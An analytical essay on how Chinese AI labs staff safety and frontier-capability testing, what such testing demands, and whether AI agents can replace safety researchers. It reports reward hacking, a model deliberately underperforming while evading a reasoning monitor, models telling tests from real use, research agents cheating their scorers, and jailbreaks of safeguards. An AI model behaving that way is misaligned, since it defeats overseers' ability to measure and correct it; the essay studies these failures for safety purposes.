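Every lab with a public chatbot in China needs people for content review, because it has to file the model with the regulator. The work involves a bank of 2,000 test questions, and the standards that took effect on 1 November 2025 also cover how training data is filtered and how workers label it, according to China Media Project. Some of this work calls for political judgement. The sample questions treat support for Uyghur culture as a threat, and they test whether a model treats human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power, or negative foreign opinion of China as a possible national security risk.

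Meeting the legal minimum doesn't take many people, though. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge each answer, checking 2,000 answers takes about 67 hours, so a company that repeated this every month would use less than half of one person's time. Writing new questions, covering pictures and video, and screening training data all add work, and a service with many millions of users will need far more. Even so, the minimum is too small to explain why a company of 300 people would have nobody left for frontier testing.

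The regulator may not be enforcing the rules very strictly either. China Chatbot, whose writer toured the labs in May 2026, reports hearing in a late-night conversation that the regulator was taking a fairly hands-off approach to let the industry develop. In its tests, models from Alibaba and DeepSeek kept closer to the Party's line, while those from Z.ai and Moonshot were more willing to discuss subjects such as China's human-rights record. It suspects that each company's culture and intended market explain this more than the regulator does. If so, how much time a lab spends on content is partly its own choice.

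The Chinese authorities have warned about frontier risks, but they have not imposed comparable duties. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which China's most influential AI standards body released in September 2025. They found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the Party's usual focus on content. A third version appeared in September 2026, and that month the regulator drew attention to loss of control and to the combination of AI and biology, according to *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

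The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't require a lab to hire a biologist. China's first national standards on AI security, finalized in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than emerging frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*.

Some labs have done frontier-safety work anyway, because their products needed it. China Chatbot's writer met a developer who trained AI agents at an unnamed company and said the main challenge was to stop the agent from hacking websites. The team had written its own internal safety framework, drawing partly on METR, an American nonprofit that tests how well AI agents can act on their own. Technicians had worked on such problems for months before the regulator issued its guidance on agents. The writer also described a tendency at every lab, including those with plenty of computing power, to deal with safety later. This impression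 came from nine days of meetings, but it suggests that a shortage of chips doesn't fully explain the delay.

### DeepSeek

It isn't clear whether DeepSeek does any red-teaming. McCarty reported that when he visited in June 2026, staff said no when asked whether they red-teamed their models. He had met the heads of data and infrastructure. DeepSeek says publicly that it red-teams its models throughout development. According to Mint, it also says it uses safety data in training to make the model itself safer.

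The staff's answer is hard to believe if taken literally. DeepSeek runs a public chatbot in China, so it has to do the question-bank testing that the Chinese standard calls red-teaming. It also published a safety report as supplementary material to its paper on the R1 model, which appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek's researchers tested R1 and several competing models on public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of their own in Chinese and English. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They rated its safety much higher when it ran behind DeepSeek's "risk control system", a filter that checks conversations for harmful content.

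People who ran R1 on their own machines did not automatically get that filter, so the lower rating applies to them. The tests also mostly measured whether the model would give a harmful answer. They didn't measure how much a skilled attacker could do with it after removing its refusals, which matters more for an open-weight model.

The conflicting accounts fit together if DeepSeek tests whether its models refuse harmful requests but does little to measure their dangerous capabilities. The staff would then have understood "red-teaming" in the American sense, while the company uses the word more broadly. At a company of DeepSeek's size, the heads of data and infrastructure would probably have noticed a large evaluation effort before a release, but they could easily have missed two or three colleagues writing test questions. This is the most likely explanation, but the only evidence for it is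 one visitor's conversations and the company's description of its own work.

DeepSeek doesn't appear to have published how many safety staff it has or named a safety team. The V3 author list had no heading for safety. Whoever handled the regulatory filing was presumably among the 17 people listed under business and compliance. Safety training probably fell to the post-training researchers, and DeepSeek neglected post-training until it began recruiting for it this year.

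DeepSeek's researchers have also worked on reward hacking, which is partly a frontier safety problem. An AI agent hacks its reward when it earns a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. In October 2026 Concordia AI reported on how DeepSeek mitigates this in its agents. The work matters for safety because an agent that learns to deceive its scorers is harder to control. But such an agent is also less useful to customers, so DeepSeek has a commercial reason to do the work, and the people doing it may well be ordinary training engineers.

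DeepSeek leaves part of its product security to its customers. Its guidance on agents, as Mint describes it, recommends restricting an agent's permissions, isolating complex tasks and requiring a person to approve important operations. This is sensible advice, and DeepSeek has few alternatives when the agent runs on someone else's computers. Leaving this work to customers also reduces the number of security staff DeepSeek needs.

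As for the release decision, Liang owns most of the company and goes to every team's meetings, so he presumably makes it himself.

### Alibaba and ByteDance

Alibaba divides safety work between the team that builds the Qwen models and the wider company's security team, according to the Future of Life Institute. This gives Qwen's developers access to far more security staff than DeepSeek could employ. It also makes safety staff hard to count, because the security department of an e-commerce and cloud-computing company does much work unrelated to AI models, such as stopping fraud. Alibaba could accurately report a very large or very small number, depending on whom it included. It seems to have published no count, and it didn't answer the Institute's 2026 survey.

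The Qwen team probably includes at least a few safety specialists. The Institute's reviewers found that Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' "misalignment propensity", their tendency to act against the intentions of the people who use or develop them. Somebody had to design, or at least run, the tests behind those disclosures. It is much harder to tell who does the work from Alibaba's published principles, which Mint summarises as reliability, safety, privacy and human oversight.

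ByteDance has created a department with "safety", or possibly "security", in its name. In August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr reported the new top-level unit, equal in rank to Seed, which builds ByteDance's models, and Flow, which builds its AI products. *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data*, the English version of the report, by Cheng, calls it an AI data and security unit. TechNode calls it a department for AI data and safety. Both are presumably translating *anquan*, which can mean either.

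Most of the department's work is on data. It grew out of a team that ByteDance set up in 2023 to support TikTok and the overseas version of Doubao. That team later took charge of buying and checking training data for Seed. It started with about 100 people: product managers, data engineers, buyers, quality controllers and operations staff, along with some security and compliance personnel. ByteDance has since merged several other data teams into it, bringing it to around 1,000 people, as many as DeepSeek reportedly wants in its entire company. Cheng's sources described the department's core function as supplying data for all of ByteDance's large models. This work includes setting standards, buying, generating and cleaning the data, and judging its quality.

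The department's leader, Adam Wang, used to run live streaming and "platform responsibility" at TikTok. The latter is probably close to content safety, since a social network has to decide what its users may post. Neither job would have involved testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Wang could hire people who can do that, and ByteDance was still working out the department's structure and staffing when 36Kr reported on it. In October, Concordia AI's newsletter had an item on "Bytedance's new safety department", which could be the same unit or a separate one. There is no public figure for how many of the 1,000 work on safety of any kind.

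ByteDance can find large numbers of people for work it considers important. According to Cheng, more than 1,000 of its staff helped evaluate data for Seedance, its video model, and more than ten data workers often supported each algorithm engineer. Tencent has offered some members of ByteDance's data teams three times their previous pay. Staffing on this scale strongly suggests that ByteDance has the money and managers to try to build a frontier safety team, but it might not fill one as easily. A thousand data workers may be easier to find than twenty people who can design a bioweapons evaluation.

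### Z.ai

Z.ai has given the only public figure for safety staff among these Chinese developers. For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies to list the teams that focused mainly on technical safety research, with their missions and approximate numbers of technical staff. Z.ai listed one team, the "Safety Center", with "10+" people. Five companies answered the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each named several teams or research areas but did not say how many people worked in them.

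Ten people would be about 1 per cent of Z.ai's staff. As Z.ai described it, their job is product safety rather than frontier safety. The Institute asked companies to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research, and Z.ai mentioned only the former. The Safety Center works on preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its refusals), on classifiers that flag harmful content, and on controls over the live service. This work falls mostly under safety training and product security in the table of jobs.

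Other answers suggest that some staff do work on frontier risks. The Institute asked whether companies had fine-tuned their latest model to excel at dangerous tasks before releasing it, a demanding test that shows what a malicious user could make the model do with some extra training. Z.ai said it had done so for one type of risk, deceptive alignment and autonomy, in which a model might hide its real aims from its trainers or act on its own. OpenAI had not done this for GPT-5.5, because it doesn't release that model's weights, but had done it for its open-weight model gpt-oss, in biology and cybersecurity. Z.ai does release weights but reported no such tests in those two fields.

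Z.ai also ticked every item on a list of emergency measures, including tested ways to withdraw a model or restrict it worldwide, a practice drill in the past year, round-the-clock contacts with government agencies, and an incident commander with a duty roster that covers every hour of the week. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours takes more than four people working 40 hours each. That would occupy much of a team of ten, though Z.ai may draw these people from other departments or let them be on call at home.

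Z.ai told the Institute that its written policy is to notify the regulator if a model tests above the company's "unacceptable-risk" threshold. But it hasn't published a safety framework, so outsiders don't know where the threshold is.

Z.ai's release decisions are better documented. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying an open release on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai carried out its safety evaluation with the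 partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A lab with a small safety team can use outside expertise in this way, at least in cybersecurity, where many firms have it.

Z.ai's engineers deliberately trained *GLM-5.3* to find security flaws, according to Axios. Yet Z.ai wrote in the model card, the description published with the model's weights, that its cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Frequent testing during training is supposed to catch this kind of surprise before the model is finished.

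The model card also shows that Z.ai has people who can run cyber evaluations. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor GLM-5.2 and about 77 for the two leading American models. Z.ai's engineers also ran GLM-5.3 on the 869 tasks in another benchmark, ExploitGym, with time limits of up to six hours per task. They limited which websites the model could reach so that it couldn't look up answers. They then ran the same benchmark on two Chinese competitors, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max.

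These engineers count as safety specialists because they have tested a dangerous capability, whether or not they belong to the Safety Center. Z.ai published the scores alongside its coding results, as evidence of how good the model is. So it had the skills, time and computing power to run long cyber evaluations, including on other companies' models, when the results were also good for sales. The model card has no results on how reliably GLM-5.3 refuses malicious requests, or on its biological and chemical weapons capabilities. A high score on the latter would not help sell the model.

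CAISI (2026), the American government's centre for testing AI models, assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 three weeks after its release in June and found its safeguards mixed. They allowed the model to help develop cyber exploits as an agent. eWeek reported that Z.ai added safeguards to the next version, GLM-5.3, that were meant to reject malicious requests while allowing legitimate defensive testing.

The company admitted it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. The model card later showed about 410,000 downloads in one month.

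The delay was also good publicity. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defenders, offered to scan open-source software for bugs, and launched a website listing more than 2,400 security flaws that it said its models had found. But a company that cared only about attention could have released the weights on the first day, and somebody at Z.ai had the authority to delay the release.

### Moonshot

Moonshot doesn't appear to have published the number of its safety staff or described a safety team. Most of its visible safety work has come after outsiders found problems. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by British and American government testers. The testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or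 carry out offensive cyber operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The review of the Kimi models that Mint described in September followed another outside exercise. By late October Moonshot was curbing the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI.

Moonshot's staff may do unpublished internal testing, and its review shows that somebody there takes such findings seriously. For a company of about 300 people, fixing the faults that outsiders report is also much cheaper than employing a team to look for them. But Moonshot published K3's weights before it began the review, so the October limits cannot affect the copies that people had downloaded.

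## What testing a frontier model requires of its testers

Whether a small company could do more of its own testing depends on how many people the work takes and what they need to know. American developers publish the most about this, mainly in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The system card Anthropic published in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, has enough detail to follow one dangerous-capability evaluation from beginning to end. The model had to design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, as part of testing whether it could help someone develop a new biological weapon.

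### Choosing the threat

Testers begin by deciding which harm they are worried about and what currently prevents it. Anthropic worried that Mythos 5 might replace the few world-leading specialists whom even a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the testers checked whether the model could design biological sequences from limited data, an ability such a project would require. Anthropic treats the result as an early indicator. A model that can't do this probably can't do the whole job, but one that can might still fail at the rest.

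Someone has to know which parts of making a weapon are difficult, and for whom. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) assumes that novices mainly lack hands-on laboratory skill, while experts lack new ideas and the ability to design new pathogens, so OpenAI tests for each group separately. If either assumption is wrong, the tests for that group measure something that doesn't matter much. Choosing which threat to test for uses almost no computing power. Labs publish little about how long it takes, but they can reuse the same analysis for several models.

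### Building and repairing the tasks

The RNA task came from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. The model receives a set of sequences, each with a score from a laboratory experiment, but no explanation of what the experiment measured. It has to predict the scores of further sequences and then design new ones to score as high as possible. Dyno has never published the data, so the model is very unlikely to have learned the answers in training. Whoever builds a task like this needs unpublished laboratory results and enough knowledge of machine learning to make the problem hard but solvable.

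Few AI companies of any size have such data, and Anthropic and OpenAI both get some of their biological tests from outside. OpenAI, for example, worked with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, on 60 questions about practical knowledge that people usually learn only by doing the work, and has kept the questions private.

Tasks also need regular repair. OpenAI is retiring two of its three tests of biological design and adding three new ones, and it may drop two other tests on which models now score too well. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long skilled people take. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports adding 73 tasks to the original 170, removing 15 and revising 53. METR had therefore removed or changed 40 per cent of the original tasks within a year of first publishing results, usually because of confusing instructions,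 faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model cheat. A lab that wrote its tests once and then moved the staff to other work would have the same problems and nobody to notice them.

### Finding people to compare with

A model's score means little without human scores to compare it with. Dyno has given the RNA task to 57 people since 2018, apparently as part of its recruitment, because Anthropic calls them "candidates". They were supposed to spend no more than two to three hours on it. If each person spent that long, the total was between 114 and 171 hours, or about three to four weeks of one person's work. That isn't much time, but Dyno collected the results over years from people at the top of a small labour market, and a lab starting from nothing would have to find a comparable group itself.

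Labs can share results from human experts, which makes this step cheaper. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a virology test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that recruited 36 virologists to take it. The virologists averaged about 22 per cent, while Mythos 5 and Astra each scored about 56 per cent. OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs for another test, on protocols for common laboratory procedures.

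In a second test with Dyno, Mythos 5 predicted whether altered virus shells would assemble properly. Anthropic had no human results for this task, so it compared the model with an older AI program specialised in proteins. This saves experts' time, but it can't show whether the model is better than an expert.

### Drawing out the model's ability

Elicitation uses most of the computing power. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a GPU, scientific software and fixed limits on time and tokens, and ran each test several times because results vary. In one version of the RNA task, the model could also learn from reports from eight earlier attempts. The table gives the maximum computing power each test could have used, assuming one GPU per attempt.

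| Test of Mythos 5 | Attempts | Limit per attempt | Maximum in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA design | 8 | 2 hours, 1 million tokens | 16 GPU-hours, 8 million tokens |
| RNA design with earlier reports | 8 | 24 hours, 2 million tokens | 192 GPU-hours, 16 million tokens |
| Virus shells, five set-ups | 40 | 24 hours, 2 million tokens | 960 GPU-hours, 80 million tokens |

Even the largest of these tests used less than half the 2,000 GPU-hours that the invented lab needed for each test. Anthropic also compared Mythos 5 with at least four older models on the virus-shell task. Running all five would take up to 4,800 GPU-hours, or 200 chips running for one day. That is about a quarter of the number of chips at which the new American rule on offshore data centres starts to apply.

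These figures leave out the chips that run the model itself while it reasons. Anthropic reports that computation in tokens, which outsiders can't convert into GPU-hours without knowing the model's size. Tests with many tasks also need far more attempts. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each model typically makes eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks, or more than 1,800 runs.

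Setting up the runs takes engineers who know the model well. The testers often need a version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal would look like a lack of ability. Anthropic made one for some of its tests, but even that version sometimes considered refusing or holding back on a few biology tasks. Its testers also found that technical errors had slightly affected their earlier scores for another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

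The software used to run a model during testing can also change the results. METR ran the same tasks in its own older system and in Inspect, AISI's free testing software. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 was 94 minutes in METR's system and 78 in Inspect, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. Some of this was chance, but METR found that o3 did significantly better in the older system. An inexperienced team might accept a result from either system without checking whether the software had affected it.

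### Grading the answers

Grading the RNA task is easy once the laboratory data exist, because software can compare the model's predictions with the measurements. A research plan can't be checked this way. In another exercise, Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease with Mythos 5. That took 192 person-hours, or almost five weeks of one person's work, not counting the time independent specialists spent grading the plans. The graders estimated that each plan would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

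Automatic grading is cheaper than human grading but can overstate a model's abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when an algorithm scored it. Labs also use AI models as graders. The blogger thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of Anthropic's system card for that model consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

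Testers also have to decide what counts as a correct answer. On the 60 questions from Gryphon Scientific, Astra scored 63 per cent, below the expert score of 80 per cent. But it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90 per cent. OpenAI prefers the higher figure as the more cautious one, because a user who got past the refusals might receive the right answers. A tester who reported only the first score would have concluded that Astra performed worse than the experts, not better.

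### Interpreting the results and advising on release

Mythos 5's average score on the RNA task beat at least three-quarters of the people who had taken it, and one of its attempts produced a better design than any of theirs. This didn't settle whether the model could replace a leading weapons specialist. Anthropic also considered other evidence, including the crop-disease exercise, where two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. But expert reviewers found that the model rarely had original ideas and would carry out plans even after noticing flaws in them. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. Anthropic had no way to check before the launch whether the model's biological designs would work.

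The people who make that decision need to understand both the biology and the weaknesses of each test, and general engineers can't easily replace them. More computing power wouldn't have made the decision.

Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 85 to 69 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. There is no evidence that Astra does, but a low score is now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

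At Anthropic, the specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement about what the findings mean for the company's risk assessment. Anthropic released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers that block dangerous requests, and planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's full biological abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies made similar choices in 2025 when tests couldn't rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons.

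Classifiers need testing too. Puresource News, a little-known news site, reported that people in a bug bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal method. If that figure is right, it is about 25 weeks of full-time work for one person. A company that publishes its weights can avoid much of this testing, since users can run the model without its classifiers, but it also can't rely on classifiers when releasing a model it is unsure about. Its specialists can only recommend publishing the weights, delaying their release or keeping them private, so their judgement about the model's abilities matters more.

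Outside testers can share some of the work, but having many of them doesn't guarantee thorough safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before the model's April release, but they were trying out real uses and weren't necessarily looking for dangers. Even expert testers need time. AISI examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring, but limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, according to OpenAI. AISI also couldn't complete its tests of Astra as an agent, the setting in which such evasion would matter most.

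### A summer of laboratory work

None of the tests above shows what people with a chatbot could do in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tried to find out. The researchers randomly divided 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could use AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on basic tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus.

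The trial had 39 sessions of four hours, and participants attended 37 on average, for a total of about 22,600 hours, or roughly 12 years of full-time work for one person. Most of those hours didn't call for scarce skills, because the trial deliberately recruited novices, and its computing needs were small. The scarce skills were needed to run the trial. The paper has 12 authors, and the trial also relied on an independent statistician, advisers on virology and national security, and staff who collected samples so that the assessors wouldn't know which group each sample came from. It also needed a secure laboratory.

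The result was still inconclusive. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The researchers had expected about 40 per cent of the AI group and 19 per cent of the other group to succeed, so they had far too few successes to compare the groups. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit. The paper came out six months after the last session, and the newest models it covered were from August 2025.

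No company could run a trial like this before every release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund this one, which shows that developers can share the cost. A Chinese developer could use the published findings, though it would have to guess how far they apply to its own models. The trial therefore provides little evidence of what a small lab could do alone, but it shows that human testing can be slow even with plenty of volunteers.

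### METR's missing measurements

METR has trouble measuring how long people take on long tasks. Its updated set has 31 tasks that should take a skilled person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other times are estimates. The older set had 14 such tasks, six of them timed.

METR didn't give a reason, but its method may explain it. emptysqua.re's review of the original work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, explains that METR paid skilled people extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours, which makes longer tasks hard to time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* adds that most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less.

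Cost alone probably doesn't explain why 26 tasks remain unmeasured. Having three people spend eight hours on each would take 624 hours, or about $94,000 at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid experienced safety researchers for a study this year. Many of the tasks take longer than eight hours, so the real cost would be higher, but still small for a frontier lab. Finding people with the right skills who can spare several days may be harder. If so, skilled testers are scarce even in the United States, where far more people have done this work. Alternatively, METR may have preferred to spend its staff's time building new tasks.

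The missing measurements matter because models now complete tasks of this length. METR's best estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. The range is wide partly because METR had few long tasks. The human times may also be too long. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* cited a calculation that uses a different definition of the time horizon. It gave Opus 4.5 only about 36 minutes if better-motivated people could have worked roughly twice as well on the longest tasks.

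### Replacing staff with AI agents

Since 2025 AI agents have become good enough at research to take over some of this labour. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* describes how the company gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a workspace, a shared forum and a single research problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 train other models to behave better.

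The researchers chose ten failures, each with several public benchmarks: sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper explaining it before seeing any results. After a separate AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip. Another program scored the trained model, and the agent tried again. The agents never saw the benchmark questions, and the researchers rejected any method that damaged the model's general abilities.

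The agents made progress on all ten. The best methods closed between 26 per cent (for sycophancy) and 96 per cent (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. These methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never been told about, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared AI agents with 28 people who had at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the alignment failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while the six researchers who tried it closed 20 per cent.

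The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their ideas, whereas the people couldn't, and because their result for each failure is the best of about 150 noisy scores. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that preserved the model's general abilities scored above zero, so the people were easy to beat. Chen and colleagues don't regard it as a direct comparison either, but they think agents could find many promising methods for people to refine. Their more useful finding for a small lab is that agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, so a lab without experienced safety researchers might lose little at that stage.

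Each agent used about $4 of Claude an hour, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, less than one person working for eight hours. The study covered 1,601 proposed methods, and training them for half an hour each would have taken about 800 H200-hours, or 33 chips running for one day. Scoring and tests on larger models would add to this.

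### What still needs specialists

The agents did safety training rather than dangerous-capability evaluation. They improved a model's behaviour on tests that people had already designed, and none of the ten failures involves measuring what a model could do for someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Software can already run attempts, compare predictions with measurements and draft tests of behaviour, but people still have to decide which threats matter, supply unpublished laboratory data and recruit virologists.

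People also have to check the agents. Chen and colleagues used another copy of Opus 4.8 to look for cheating, and found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some built training data that imitated the benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan. A monitor might miss a model that hid its reasoning better, so someone has to judge whether that has happened. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only a few general abilities, and didn't check whether the improvements would survive the long reinforcement learning that companies use to train models for other tasks.

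AI may still reduce how much expertise a tester needs. The crop-disease exercise suggests that a general biologist with a strong model can sometimes match a specialist, so a lab might write decent biology tests without hiring a leading virologist. This is a guess based on one exercise, in which six teams did a different kind of work. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific performance from its models still takes substantial scientific expertise and skill with language models, and often several attempts. Hong and colleagues' novices, who had neither the expertise nor the skill, got little help from AI. A general engineer with a chatbot is probably closer to those novices than to the biologists.

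### Whether a lean Chinese lab could copy the method

Most of what the August study used is available in China. Anthropic released the agents' software. Some of the models the agents improved were Chinese, including small versions of Alibaba's Qwen. In a longer run, 12 agents spent a week working on all ten failures at once in a 32-billion-parameter GLM model from Z.ai, and another 12 did the same with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen. The study needed only modest computing power, and a lab without H200s could presumably use other chips and train for longer.

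Access to a strong enough agent could be harder. Using Claude to develop competing models already violates Anthropic's terms of service, according to a company statement quoted by a commenter in the Hacker News thread *System Card*. Anthropic's newer models also have filters for requests about building frontier models. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 passes such requests to Opus 4.8, the model that Chen and colleagues used. The filter alone might therefore not stop a Chinese lab, but the lab would still be breaking the terms.

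A Chinese lab could use its own model as the agent instead. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the safety gap in about 60 hours, while the released version of Opus, after Anthropic's full safety training, closed 72 per cent. The agent therefore needn't be more capable than the model it is training. GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 might be good enough, but the study used only Claude for the agents and the monitors that caught them cheating.

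A company the size of Moonshot might need only one or two engineers to run such a system, though that is a guess. They would probably come from post-training, which DeepSeek is now expanding. But the system would mostly make the model behave better by default, and users can undo much of that in an open-weight model by training it further. The company would still need specialists to find out what the model can do after that training.

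## The supply of frontier-safety specialists in China

Nobody appears to have counted the people in China who have tested a powerful AI model for dangerous abilities. Researchers have counted papers, research groups and conference authors, and a few insiders have guessed at the size of company teams. Depending on the figure, specialists look plentiful or very rare.

### What counts as experience

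Safety specialists can have very different amounts of experience. Suppose a doctoral student in Shanghai writes 200 questions about chemical weapons, puts them to six open-weight models and publishes how often each one refuses. She counts as a specialist because she has designed and run a safety test. But she has probably never tested what a model can do with tools over several days, worked towards a release date, or told a manager that a result was too uncertain to rely on. An engineer who spent a month running cyber benchmarks on an unreleased model may have done all of this and published nothing.

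The loosest definition of a frontier-safety specialist counts everyone who has co-written a frontier-safety paper, including students. A narrower one counts people who research safety full-time, so it would drop a student who graduated and went to work on advertising software. The strictest counts only people who have tested a near-frontier model before its release, which can include engineers but leaves out most academics.

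The choice matters because the labs wouldn't need many people. The hypothetical lab that wanted to run 40 tests by hand needed 15 specialists, so nine Chinese developers that each wanted the same number would need 135. China almost certainly has 135 people who have written a paper on frontier safety, but it may not have 135 who have tested a model before release.

### Papers and research groups

Concordia AI has the longest series of figures. For its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it collected papers on frontier safety to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially, leaving out work on smaller models and on protecting AI systems from theft or intrusion. It released the 2026 edition on 14 July, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives the edition's main figures.

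| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | 13, with a lower bar |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 |
| June 2025 | About 36 | |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 at universities |

The number of papers published each month almost quadrupled in two years, though April 2026 may have been an unusually busy month. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, co-wrote roughly one paper in ten.

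To identify the key groups in 2024, Concordia looked at the last two or three names on each paper, which usually belong to the senior people who guided the work. A group qualified if at least one member was among those names on three or more papers. The group count therefore measures active senior researchers and gives little indication of how many people work under them. For instance, Concordia counted two Tsinghua groups as one because the same professor, Huang Minlie, led the relevant work at both.

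The rise from 11 groups to 28 is also weaker evidence of growth in the number of specialists than it looks. If Concordia kept its three-paper threshold, a group that wrote two papers in 2024 and eight in 2026 would have joined the list even if it hired no one. Similarly, more papers could come from more people or from the same people publishing faster.

The papers cover much more than testing. Alignment, meaning work on getting models to act as people intend, was the most common subject in 2024. Concordia also counted papers on watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-written text) and on detecting faked video, and the researchers who wrote those may know nothing about eliciting a model's cyber abilities. Other researchers have written the kind of question that some dangerous-capability evaluations use. Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench included more than 200 questions on subjects such as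 biological and chemical harm, malware and attacks on infrastructure, and a Tianjin University group tested models for power-seeking. But the tests that American developers now rely on most give a model software, data and many hours. Building those tests takes different skills from writing questions.

Two of the 11 groups in 2024 were not Chinese labs in the usual sense. Microsoft Research Asia belongs to an American company, and the ByteDance researchers who did the relevant work were in the United States.

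### From papers to people

Concordia's figures allow a very rough estimate of the number of authors. If output rose steadily between June 2025 and April 2026, the total for those 11 months was about 500 papers. If each paper had seven authors and each author worked on two papers, both invented figures, about 1,750 people co-wrote a frontier-safety paper in that period. Many of them would be students who helped with one or two experiments, and some would live outside China.

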